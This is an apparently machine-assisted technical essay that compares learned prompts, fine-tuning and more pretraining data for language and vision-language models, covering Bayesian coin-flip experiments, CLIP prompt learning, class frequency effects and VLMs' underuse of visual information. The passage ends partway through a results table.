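No other sequence of flips solves the problem. The target needs weight at 0.2 and 0.8 and none in between. A predictor that starts with equal weight on every bias always ends up with its weight in a single hump, and more flips only make the hump narrower. Over 50 flips, the right predictor has a regret of about 0.7 because it has to find out which coin it has. The pretrained predictor's regret is about 1.5, and a prompt of one head and one tail raises it slightly.

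A different pretraining mixture can change this. If it contained only coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, in equal numbers, a prompt with as many heads as tails would leave the two biases equally likely. Genewein and colleagues construct a predictor that treats the prompt as a program specifying the desired mixture. They also show that a universal predictor, which gives some weight to every process a computer could simulate, can imitate any of those processes after a suitable prompt, though the prompt may need to be very long.

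These constructions are artificial, but language models resemble them somewhat, since they can use descriptions of a task as well as examples. A sentence explaining that each sequence comes from one of two coins might achieve what no sequence of flips can, if the model has learned to act on such descriptions.

### Learned prompts against changed weights

To test the theory, Genewein and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Both learned from 100-flip sequences of coins with every bias. They then adapted the networks to the 0.2 coin or to the two-coin mixture, using 256,000 sequences of 50 flips. They compared four kinds of six-position prefix with five ways of changing weights, including full fine-tuning and, for the transformer, LoRA.

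On the single coin, a soft prompt brought both networks to the best possible performance. The researchers also tried all 64 possible sequences of six actual flips, and none did. Six flips can produce a prediction of 0.125 or 0.25, but not 0.2, and they provide little evidence. The pretrained networks' internal states mainly tracked the number of flips so far and the ratio of heads to tails, so the soft prompt's six learned vectors, which needn't match any real flips, may be able to imitate a much longer sequence. Predictions stayed good up to 200 flips, four times the length used in tuning.

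On the two-coin mixture, no prefix reached the optimum. The soft prompt improved on the untuned network, but lengthening it from 6 vectors to 25 helped only marginally. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum in both networks, and so did LoRA in the transformer. The theory covers only prompts made of real tokens, so it didn't guarantee that soft prompts would fail here. However, fine-tuning permanently changes the network and can make it worse at predicting the original coins.

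### Soft prompts on untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues also learned prompts for untrained networks with random weights. Prefixes of actual coin flips did not help, but a soft prompt made the transformer nearly optimal on the two-coin mixture. Another soft prompt made it nearly optimal on coins of every bias, where it had to estimate each coin's bias as the flips came in. Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM.

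The Bayesian account can't explain this, because an untrained network has no pretraining mixture to shift. Hsu and Lai's theorem about transformers with random weights makes the result less surprising. An attention layer computes weighted averages even without training, and estimating a coin's bias mostly means averaging flips.

A soft prompt that works therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the skill in pretraining, even if the prompt works on new inputs and contains no answers. This weakens the case for using prefix-tuning to test for latent abilities. A useful control is to learn the same kind of prompt for a copy of the model with random weights, as Zhong, Friedman and Chen did for factual questions. If the copy does nearly as well, the original's success is weak evidence that the model learned the skill in pretraining.

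Testing on longer inputs may also help. The untrained transformer's predictions quickly got worse after 50 flips, the length used in tuning, whereas the pretrained one's stayed accurate on the single coin. This comparison is only suggestive, since a single coin is an easier task.

### Choosing the evidence

If a prompt is evidence, the best prompt is the one that best distinguishes the target from its rivals, and it need not look typical of the target. Suppose the predictor knows only two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.7, and the target is the 0.7 coin. Seven heads and three tails favour the target by about 340 to 1, but ten heads in a row favour it by about 276,000 to 1. Wenliang and colleagues searched every prompt up to a fixed length and found that all heads was always best for this target. Working that out in advance requires knowing what else was in the pretraining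 mixture.

This also affects in-context examples. In another experiment, Wenliang and colleagues trained networks on records of players of varying skill repeatedly choosing between two slot machines. The networks played worse when prompted with examples of expert play than with the best prompts the search found. With those prompts, they won as much as they did with expert examples four times as long.

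*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in ordinary language of how a prompt can leave the task ambiguous. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" could mean either capitals or largest cities, so it leaves the answer for the United States open. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out capitals. In a test that paired countries with sports, Qwen3-235B, a large language model, reached 60% accuracy with eight distinctive examples and 20% with eight ambiguous ones. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves more generally that if a prompt doesn't distinguish between two tasks, some error remains however well the model has learned both.

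If a task's prior weight is exactly zero, no number of examples can help, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero. But Tong and colleagues point out that a model may be able to do such a task as a series of familiar steps. They prove that the total error is then at most the sum of the errors at each step.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on six-digit addition and treated seven-digit addition as the new task. One plan for solving it used only operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition and multiplying by ten, and the model's confidence in the correct result stayed fairly steady from step to step. Another plan included seven-digit additions as steps, and it did worse than asking for the answer directly. The researchers wrote the plans and gave the model extra training on the steps of the first, so the experiment doesn't show that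 a model can find such a plan by itself. It does suggest that breaking a task into steps helps only if the model can do every step.

### Do large language models update this way?

A Bayesian predictor's current forecast equals the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. For example, after one head and seven tails, the coin formula gives a 0.2 probability of heads. Another head would raise this to 3/11 and another tail would lower it to 2/11, and the weighted average of the two is 0.2. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that language models violated this property. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian theory requires, and they concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

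Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They read the probability of heads directly from open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Every model started with a bias towards heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction training, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Including actual flips in the prompt worked much better, although even 100 didn't fully correct the predictions.

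The updates looked Bayesian, except that older flips counted for less. The best fit for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model multiplied all earlier evidence by 0.88 at each new flip, so the total never exceeds about eight flips' worth, however long the prompt. For the instruction-trained version, the factor was 0.47, or about two flips' worth. A model that discounts evidence this way could never become as certain of its task as optimal prompting requires. But in this experiment the coin's bias switched from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through, and a Bayesian who expected changes would also discount old flips. These models may therefore forget less than the fitted factors imply when the task stays the same.

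In *BayesBench*, a later test at Meta, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) kept the coin's bias fixed. They showed seven language models 100 flips and compared their predictions with the formula $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often moved too little and those of larger models too far towards 0 or 1. A different starting belief can't easily explain the overshoot after so many flips. It may happen because models trained to answer questions respond to "Predict the next flip" with their best guess instead of the odds.

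The smallest Qwen model's average error was 0.26 with one flip per message and 0.15 with ten, though a Bayesian predictor would treat both formats the same. In a second task, larger models were better at identifying a film viewer's type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of that viewer's ratings.

Genewein and colleagues expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. The *BayesBench* results support this for how models infer the task, but not for the predictions they then make. The models tested, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, had 3 to 70 billion parameters and were well behind the best models of late 2026, so the question remains open for current systems. For now, the Bayesian account is better at predicting which tasks a prompt can bring out than the exact probabilities a model will give.

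### What carries over to VLMs

The derivation assumes a single network that learns to predict the next token across one collection of tasks. A VLM like LLaVA doesn't fit this assumption well, because its developers joined two separately trained networks. At best, the derivation describes how the language model processes the image vectors it receives.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports results that loosely fit the account. In its object-detection tests, the most reliable soft prompts started as copies of the vector for a blank space, so that training began from the frozen model's normal behaviour. These prompts beat the frozen model on all eight image datasets where it already had some ability. They failed on medical images, which would be expected if medical detection had little or no weight in the pretraining mixture, but too few labelled examples or an encoder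 that misses the relevant detail could also explain the failure.

This question is hard to answer mainly because outsiders rarely know what a VLM's pretraining contained. Even when the data are open and researchers can count how often a concept appears, they still have to decide what counts as a task. Reading an unfamiliar type of pressure gauge could be a new task, or just the familiar task of reading a dial applied to a new kind of image. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that "substantially new" is hard to define for large models, partly because such models can combine sophisticated procedures in ways they never have before. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they call a task covered whenever a prompt works and new whenever it fails.

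A task can also be out of reach in practice when its weight is small but not zero. Suppose it makes up a millionth of the mixture and each worked example favours it by four to one. Reaching even odds would then take ten examples, but LLaVA-1.5 has room for only about seven pictures, including the one being asked about. Six examples would leave the odds at roughly 240 to 1 against the task. Models that accept longer inputs have room for more examples, and a soft prompt may fit more evidence into the same space, but neither helps if the weight is zero.

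Researchers could avoid the circularity by choosing a set of tasks, training a small VLM on all but one, and then testing whether a prompt can get the model to do the omitted task. They would know in advance which task was missing, as Genewein and colleagues did in their coin experiments.

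## In image classification, what do learned prompts, fine-tuning and more pretraining data each add?

Whether pretraining covered a task is easier to check for image classification than for most tasks, because each test has a fixed list of classes. When the pretraining data are public, researchers can count how many pictures of each class they contain. Experiments so far suggest that learned prompts mostly help a model use distinctions that its image encoder already makes. Full fine-tuning can change those distinctions, which helps on some unusual kinds of image and on many tasks with thousands of labelled examples. More pretraining data helps rare classes most, but each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as many examples as the one before.

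### How CLIP picks a class

Let $v$ be CLIP's vector for a photograph $x$, and let $t_k$ be its vector for "a photo of a [class]" with the name of class $k$ filled in. Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MINT*, write the probability that CLIP gives to class $k$ as

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}.$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences between cosines. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and a photograph has a cosine of 0.26 with the phrase for a tulip and 0.24 with the phrase for a rose. CLIP then gives the tulip a probability of 88% and the rose 12%. If a different prompt raised the rose's cosine to 0.27 and left the tulip's unchanged, the rose's probability would rise to 73%.

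A text prompt, whether written or learned, changes only the class vectors $t_k$. The image vector $v$ stays the same, so if the encoder gives a tulip and a rose the same vector, no text prompt can make the model classify them differently.

Picking the class with the highest cosine similarity is a form of linear classification, since each class has one direction and an image goes to the class whose direction it matches best. A text prompt can only give directions that the frozen text encoder can produce from the prompt and the class name, while a classifier trained on labelled images can use any direction. So no fixed text prompt can classify images more accurately than the best linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors.

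*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) compares the prompt "a photo of a [class]" with a trained linear classifier for one CLIP model, which gives a rough idea of the room for improvement. On 102 kinds of flower, the prompt scored 76.0% and the classifier 98.6%. The scores were 77.5% and 91.5% on 196 models of car, and 74.8% and 85.2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of animals and objects. On Caltech101, a set of 101 easily distinguished object types, they were 95.8% and 97.6%, so even a perfect prompt could add little. The classifiers learned from complete training sets, so a prompt learned from a handful of images may fall well short of them.

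### CoOp, CoCoOp and classes left out of training

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced CoOp (Context Optimization), which replaces prompt words such as "a photo of a" with vectors trained to raise the probability of the correct class on a small set of labelled images. One version uses the same vectors for every class and another learns a separate set for each. With a few labelled images, CoOp did far better than carefully tuned written prompts.

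*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that context learned on some of a dataset's classes generalised poorly to the rest, and attributed this to overfitting. The training objective makes overfitting easy because it rewards context vectors that work well in front of the training class names, but does not constrain what the text encoder does with other names. If the method learns separate vectors for each class, it has none for a new class.

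This suggests testing a learned prompt on classes it wasn't trained on. If its vectors mean something like "this is a close-up of a flower", they should also help with kinds of flower that weren't in the training set. A prompt that helps only with its training classes has probably stored something about those classes, as some of the learned prompts for factual questions did.

The 2022 paper's remedy was CoCoOp, which gives every image its own prompt. A small two-layer network $h_\theta$ reads the image vector and produces a shift, which CoCoOp adds to each learned vector $p_m$. In the notation used here, the formula in *CoPL* (2023) is

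$$p_m(x) = p_m + h_\theta(v).$$

CoCoOp generalised much better than CoOp to unseen classes and showed some promise on other datasets. *MSGCoOp* (2025) notes that CoCoOp also needs more computation. CoOp can compute its class vectors once and reuse them, whereas CoCoOp runs the text encoder on every class name for each image, which means 1,000 texts per photograph on ImageNet. CoCoOp's classifier is no longer linear, so the ceiling described above doesn't apply. But it still receives the image only as $v$, so two pictures with the same vector get the same answer.

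A later method, ProGrad, keeps CoOp's fixed prompt but restricts its training. According to *MSGCoOp*, it updates the prompt only in directions that agree with unmodified CLIP's predictions. This protects what CLIP could already do, but presumably also limits how far the prompt can correct CLIP's mistakes.

### Learned vectors inside the image encoder

Visual prompt tuning puts learned vectors among the image patches, so unlike CoOp it can change $v$. *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms. The shallow form adds vectors only at the first layer. The deep form adds new ones at every layer and discards the outputs of the old ones, which makes it a kind of prefix-tuning. Like any other prefix, these vectors can't change how a layer divides attention among the patches. Both forms also train a new classification layer on top of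 the frozen network, so the method is not purely prompting.

*Facing the Elephant in the Room* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared deep visual prompts with full fine-tuning on 19 datasets. The main model, a transformer with 86 million weights trained to classify labelled photographs, resembles a VLM's visual encoder but has no text side. Seven of the datasets contain ordinary photographs, four contain medical or satellite images, and eight involve tasks such as counting objects or judging distances and angles. With 800 training images per dataset, the prompts did better on 16 of the 19. With 10,000, full fine-tuning matched or beat the prompts on most of the datasets large enough to test.

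| Dataset | Prompts, 800 images | Full fine-tuning, 800 | Prompts, 10,000 images | Full fine-tuning, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 77.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Sun397 (scenes) | 51.0 | 39.5 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 96.2 | 95.7 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| Resisc45 (aerial images) | 83.4 | 83.2 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| Patch Camelyon (tissue slides) | 77.9 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
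| Retinopathy (retina photographs) | 73.1 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Clevr (counting objects) | 68.2 | 55.4 | 84.4 | 93.4 |
| SmallNORB (viewing angle) | 31.2 | 26.2 | 87.2 | 94.0 |

Full fine-tuning did better than prompts on the two medical datasets even with 800 images, though by only 0.2 points on Retinopathy. The two methods nearly tied on the satellite and aerial sets. So knowing that images are far from web photographs isn't enough to predict which method will do better. The effect of extra data was clearest on the retina photographs, where going from 800 to 10,000 images added 4.3 points with full fine-tuning and 1.5 with prompts.

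Han and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the task and the images each differ from those in pretraining. They measured the difference in images by comparing the statistics of the two image collections. With little data, they recommend full fine-tuning only when the task is similar and the images are different, as with the tissue slides. They reason that the pretrained features may not suit the new images, so the weights that compute those features have to change. When the images are similar, the features already work and it is better to leave them unchanged.

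Han and colleagues found that overfitting only partly explains prompts' advantage over full fine-tuning, which adjusts 86 million weights on 800 images. Both methods overfitted on nearly all the counting and measuring tasks, but on the photographs and the medical and satellite images, they saw overfitting in only one case. Training the prompts and all the weights together did worst of all, averaging 72.8% on the photographs against 79.5% for prompts alone, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having extra vectors to adjust. They conclude that preserving the original features matters. Preserving them isn't enough, though, because training only a new classification layer leaves them unchanged and gives lower accuracy than prompts.

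The headline result of 16 wins out of 19 also depends heavily on how the network was pretrained. In the appendix, Han and colleagues repeat the comparison on three other networks. With Swin, a different transformer design also pretrained on labelled images, prompts won on 6 of the 19 datasets. They won on only 4 with MAE, which learns without labels by filling in hidden patches, and on 4 with MoCo, another method that needs no labels. Prompts sometimes lost by a wide margin. On CIFAR-100 with MAE, they scored 8.2%, while full fine-tuning scored 24.6%.

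Much of that weakness seems to come from poor initial values. Wang, Cheng and colleagues found that during training, the learned vectors become statistically more like the image-patch vectors, so they initialized the prompts with copies of patch vectors from the target images instead of random numbers. On networks pretrained with MAE, this raised average accuracy by 10 to 30 points over ordinary visual prompts. It also beat full fine-tuning in 19 of 24 cases while training less than 0.4% as many values. The frozen networks could evidently do much more than the earlier prompts had shown.

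CLIP's image encoder learned from captions, so none of these four networks matches it exactly. For VLMs that answer in text, the closest comparison on unusual images is the object-detection study described earlier, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, in which soft prompts and LoRA both failed on medical images. But both methods had only ten labelled examples per set, compared with Han and colleagues' 800, and detection is harder than classification. Han and colleagues also ran a small test of LoRA on their image-only network and saw a similar trend relative to full fine-tuning as the data grew.

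### What ten times as many examples buys

All these methods start from a pretrained model, and a class that was rare in pretraining tends to start from a low score. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this for 4,029 concepts, such as the class names in standard tests. They counted an image-caption pair as an example of a concept if its caption contained the words and an automatic tagger also found the concept in the image. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models, trained on four public datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs, none of which had any further training for the tests. (They also studied 24 models that generate images, with similar results.)

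Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count. The averages are for two CLIP models with the same image encoder design, one trained on CC-12M (12 million pairs) and the other on LAION-400M (400 million).

| Examples of the class found in pretraining | CC-12M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1 to 10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10 to 100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
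| 1,000 to 10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

A straight line on this scale means that accuracy is about $a + b \log_{10} n$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $b$ is the gain from ten times as many. Gaining $\Delta$ points then requires $10^{\Delta/b}$ times as many examples. The second and last rows of the table are three tenfold increases apart, which gives a $b$ of about 10.5 for CC-12M and 6.2 for LAION-400M. Ten more points therefore take about 9 times as many examples for CC-12M and about 41 times as many for LAION-400M.

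By this formula, a class with 100 examples in LAION-400M would need about 4,000 more to gain ten points, and another 160,000 or so to gain the next ten. Each one-point gain takes about 45% more examples, however many the class already has. The last tenfold step for LAION-400M brought 9.4 points, more than the average of 6.2, so the formula probably overstates how many more examples fairly common classes need.

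The trend held when Udandarao and colleagues analysed a model whose pretraining data left out the 50 million images most similar to the test images, and when they analysed models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions. It also held whether the prompt was the bare class name, "a photo of a [class]" or an average over 80 templates. So better templates raise scores but don't remove the disadvantage of rare classes.

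But the formula compares different classes, and adding examples of one class might have a different effect, because rare classes may also be harder to recognize. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, and CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Many of those concepts are bird species, snakes and variants of aircraft, which would be hard to tell apart even if they were common. The gap was also smaller for larger models.

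The table also shows that a class's own examples matter less than the formula suggests. The LAION-400M model scored 52.1% on classes with at most ten examples, twice the CC-12M model's score on equally rare classes. It must have benefited from what it learned from other examples. A larger LAION-400M model averaged 60.4% on classes with no examples. Some of those classes probably did have examples, because Udandarao and colleagues set the image tagger to avoid false matches, even if that meant missing real ones. A model can also get a class right by ruling out the others on the list. A count of zero in this kind of study is therefore weak evidence that the model's prior weight on a task is zero.

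### A missing name or a missing category

A class's name may be rare in the captions because people usually call it something else. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, give the example of "cash machine", which appears in LAION's captions about a tenth as often as "ATM". They had a language model list synonyms for each class, counted how often each synonym occurred in the captions, and filtered out captions that used the word in another sense, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". The counts again correlated closely with accuracy. CLIP's accuracy is up to 80% on ImageNet as a whole but less than 10% on some rare classes, including the night snake.

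Parashar and colleagues then tried two remedies on a frozen CLIP-style model trained on LAION-400M. The first replaces the official class name in OpenAI's hand-written templates with its most frequent synonym. The second searches LAION's captions for 500 images per class, trains a linear classifier on their image vectors, and combines that classifier with the prompt-based one. Neither uses training images from the datasets below.

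| Dataset | Class name alone | OpenAI's templates | Most frequent synonyms | 500 retrieved images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 28.6 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 51.5 |
| Flowers | 63.8 | 68.0 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Textures | 48.8 | 54.5 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Cars | 78.1 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| Aircraft | 12.6 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 29.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.7 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 65.9 |
| Food | 80.1 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

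On flowers, changing the names added 8.6 points, and the retrieved images added only another 2.2. The model already knew those flowers by names other than the ones in the test. On aircraft, better names added 1.3 points and the retrieved images added 11.6. A label such as "707-320" has no everyday synonym, so changing the prompt could help only a little.

The 11.6-point gain must come from differences between aircraft that were already present in the image vectors but that the text encoder's class vectors failed to pick out. The image encoder stayed frozen, and the 500 images came from the same dataset the model had trained on. When a better class name doesn't help, the remedy depends on whether the image vectors distinguish the classes. If they do, but no phrase picks the classes out, some labelled images and a linear classifier are enough. If they don't, the encoder has to be retrained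 or replaced. Aircraft accuracy was still only 29.6% with the linear classifier, perhaps because the image vectors don't distinguish some of the aircraft, though captions found by text search are also an unreliable source of labels.

The satellite images in EuroSAT gave different results from every other dataset in the table. Changing only the prompt's wording doubled accuracy from 28.6% to 57.5%, the largest gain from prompting on any dataset. Adding retrieved images then lowered it to 51.5%, probably because a search for captions about forests or pastures finds mostly pictures taken from the ground. More data of the wrong kind didn't help, while a prompt could specify the kind of picture. The results also show that a model can classify an unfamiliar type of image fairly well with the right prompt.

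Parashar and colleagues' results can also be used to compare better prompts with more pretraining data. With OpenAI's templates, a model trained on LAION-400M averaged 52.5% accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes across nine datasets. A model trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many image-text pairs, averaged 58.4%. Replacing class names in the prompts with frequent synonyms raised the LAION-400M model's accuracy to 56.9%, a gain about three quarters as large. On the more common classes, the extra data added 2.9 points and the synonyms 2.1. Combining the larger dataset with the synonyms raised accuracy on the rare classes to 61.8%.

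These figures provide a check on the log-linear relation because they compare the same classes before and after an increase in data. Gains of 5.9 and 2.9 points from five times as much data correspond to about 8 and 4 points from ten times as much, one above and one below the 6.2 points calculated earlier. But the data increased for all classes at once, so the figures don't show what would happen if a developer collected more pictures of only one class.

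For some classes, a developer may not be able to find more pretraining data. MetaCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP, was trained on data from a web search for 500,000 phrases, with up to 20,000 image-text pairs kept for each. Parashar and colleagues found that over half of the phrases had fewer than 50 pairs. One of these phrases was "Gyromitra", a fungus.

### Why answering models do worse than CLIP

VLMs that answer in text often use CLIP as their visual encoder, yet they can be much worse than CLIP at classifying images. Zhang and colleagues tested ten such models in 2024. LLaVA-1.5 named the right ImageNet class for 22.8% of images, while the CLIP model that supplies its encoder scored 74.8%. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because CLIP chose from a list of 1,000 names, while LLaVA-1.5 had to generate the exact name without the full list, which wouldn't have fitted into its input.

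Two other wordings of the question gave LLaVA-1.5 scores of 19.7% and 21.6%, so these rewordings didn't help. A different way of reading out the answer helped a lot. Zhang and colleagues computed how likely the model was to write each of the 1,000 names and took the likeliest, which raised the score to 35.3%. Next, they corrected for names that the model tends to write whatever the picture shows, by scoring each name as

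$$t \cdot P(\text{name} \mid \text{image, question}) + (1-t) \cdot P(\text{name} \mid \text{question}).$$

When $t$ is greater than 1, the second term subtracts part of the probability that the name would have without the image. This raised the score to 47.6%. On cars, the same procedure raised LLaVA-1.5 from 0.0% to 48.8% without changing its weights. The model had scored zero largely because it did not produce names in the form that the test required.

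After all this, LLaVA-1.5 was still 27 points behind CLIP on ImageNet and 29 behind on cars. Zhang and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to training data. They counted how often each ImageNet class appeared in the data used to teach LLaVA-1.5 to connect images with text. Its accuracy was 82.7% on classes with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% on classes with fewer than 10. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes had no correlation with these counts, so the rare classes were not harder to recognise in themselves. A linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer classified 77.1% of images correctly. Because the probe learned from ImageNet's labelled training images, this result shows that the model's vectors separate the classes but doesn't show that the model can name them.

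Some of the difference between 82.7% and 3.0% may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct only if it contained the official class name. A model that wrote "ATM" for a cash machine would have been marked wrong. Official names that are rare in the training data are the most likely to have a more popular alternative.

Better evidence for the role of data comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained only LLaVA-1.5's projector on ImageNet's labelled images, leaving the visual encoder and language model frozen. Accuracy rose to 85.7%, about the same as a linear classifier on CLIP's own vectors (85.2%), and no longer correlated with class frequency. Also training the language model with LoRA added at most 0.3 points on three smaller datasets and was too unstable to finish on ImageNet. Training on captions that mentioned the class name worked too, raising accuracy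 on flowers from 5.9% to 92.0%, compared with 97.6% for plain labels.

This kind of training can damage other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had generated from Wikipedia pages. The questions were about objects in ImageNet pictures, such as where a pictured animal comes from, and guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-1.5 got 38.0% right before the extra training and 30.6% after training on ImageNet alone. After training on a mix of ImageNet images and its original training data, it got 49.8% right and still classified 84.4% of ImageNet images correctly. A prompt doesn't carry this risk, because deleting it restores the original model.

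Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, argue that flawed tests account for much of the gap between answering models and CLIP. Four of the five newer models they tested could take all 1,000 class names in the prompt. LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, gave an answer that wasn't on the list for 27% of images and scored 43.4% when only exact matches counted. Matching each stray answer to the class name with the most similar text vector raised its score to 52.7%. Leaving out the list and matching free answers the same way raised it to 62.0%. Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, inflate scores. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% with three random wrong options, 90.7% with three easily confused ones and 74.7% with the full list.

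ImageNet's labels are also a problem. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the images of 625 classes and found that 38% showed objects from more than one class. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and that of the best CLIP-style model rose from 84.1% to 87.1%, so the gap between them shrank from 7.7 points to 4.8. The relabelling left out most wild animals because they are hard to identify without expertise. Their classes include many of the rare, specific names that answering models could be expected to miss, so the true gap across all of ImageNet may be larger.

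These corrections reduce the gap that Zhang and colleagues reported, but they hardly affect the projector experiment, which used the same model before and after training. Better scoring could not have raised LLaVA-1.5 to 85.7%, since the model reached only 47.6% even when forced to choose among the class names. All the models in both studies are well behind the best models of late 2026, and it is unclear how much of the gap remains in current models.

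## Why do models answer wrongly when the visual information is still inside them?

LLaVA-1.5 was much worse at classifying images than the CLIP encoder inside it, partly because some class names were rare in LLaVA's training data. Fu and colleagues looked for the same kind of gap in tasks that need no names or facts, such as judging which of two objects is closer to the camera. They found a gap in all six tasks they tried, and training the language model usually narrowed it more than training any other part. They concluded that VLMs already contain the visual information these tasks need but don't use it effectively.

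Later studies of pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana, mostly reach the same conclusion. However, a simple program can sometimes read an answer from a model's vectors even if the model never learned the steps to reach it. In that case, a better prompt may not be enough.

### Six tasks that need only the image

In the depth task, the model sees two boxed objects in an image and picks the nearer one. In three other tasks, it sees one marked point in one image and four in a second image, and picks which of the four corresponds to the single point. In low-level matching, the right answer is the same spot in the same scene, under different light or from another viewpoint. In semantic correspondence, it is the same part of a similar object, such as the left ear of another cat. In the object affordance task, it is a part with the same function, such as a handle.

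In the last two tasks, the model compares whole images. For art style, it picks which of two paintings shares the style of a third. For 3D object awareness, it has to find the odd one out among three or four pictures, where the rest show the same object from different angles.

Fu and colleagues ran these tasks on four VLMs with the same language model, Vicuna, but different visual encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, DINOv2 from images alone, and the fourth encoder from ImageNet's class labels. They report that only the projector was trained when each encoder was joined to Vicuna, so each VLM contained the same encoder they also tested on its own.

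They took three measurements. One is a direct readout, which skips the language model and works from the encoder's vectors. For the three matching tasks, it picks the point whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the reference point's. For the odd one out, it picks the image whose overall vector is least like the others, and for art style it compares statistics that capture texture but not layout. These rules need no training. For depth, the readout uses an added network trained to predict how far away each part of the scene is, then compares the average predicted distances inside the two boxes.

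The other measurements were the VLM's own multiple-choice answer and its blind baseline, with a blank image. These are the results with DINOv2.

| Task | Guessing | Direct readout | VLM's answer | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Low-level matching | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Semantic correspondence | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Object affordance | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
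| Art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| 3D object awareness | 32.5% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On the depth task, the image added less than 6 points to the blind score, while the readout scored 23 points higher than the VLM's answers. On low-level matching, the VLM scored higher with a blank image than with the real one. Scores can fall below the guessing rate because the VLMs chose some letters much more often than others, and a letter they chose often may be correct less than a quarter of the time. The most frequently chosen letters were much the same with and without the image.

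The other encoders gave similar results. With CLIP, the readout scored 53.2% on low-level matching, while the VLM scored 18.1%. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it wasn't the best on any. Developers who rank encoders by the scores of the VLMs built on them could therefore reject a good encoder.

Fu and colleagues saw the same kind of drop in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had also trained the encoders for use in those VLMs, so the drop is not limited to language models that have never trained on images. The four main VLMs received several pictures stitched into one, which might also have lowered their scores. On the odd-one-out task, Fu and colleagues therefore also tested three VLMs that accept separate pictures. The best of these, Qwen-VL, scored 43.0%, or 45.2% with one worked example, while even the weakest of the four encoders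 reached 48.2% with a direct readout.

### Where the answer goes wrong

Fu and colleagues tested whether the projector or the language model destroys the information before the model answers. They repeated the readouts at every layer for four of the tasks, leaving out depth and 3D object awareness. Accuracy generally held up through the projector and almost all of the language model. With DINOv2, it fell sharply in the last layer on object affordance and art style. They suspect that this layer mostly serves to produce the next word, so it keeps less visual detail.

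Next, they tried to improve the prompt by putting 1, 5 or 10 learned vectors in front of it and training these on 1,000 examples of each task, with the model frozen. A single vector raised accuracy only slightly, and 5 or 10 added little more. They concluded that sensitivity to the prompt was not the bottleneck.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, training 16.7 million parameters each time so that no part had an advantage in size. Training the language model improved accuracy the most on most tasks. The improvement was less clear on 3D object awareness, perhaps because the training images were computer renderings that covered only part of what the test contained.

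The paper shows these accuracies only as bars, but it gives exact figures for how unevenly the models chose their letters. It uses total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for each letter to appear as often as it does among the correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters and a model picks A three quarters of the time, the distance is 50%.

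| Task | Before fine-tuning | Encoder trained | Projector trained | Language model trained |
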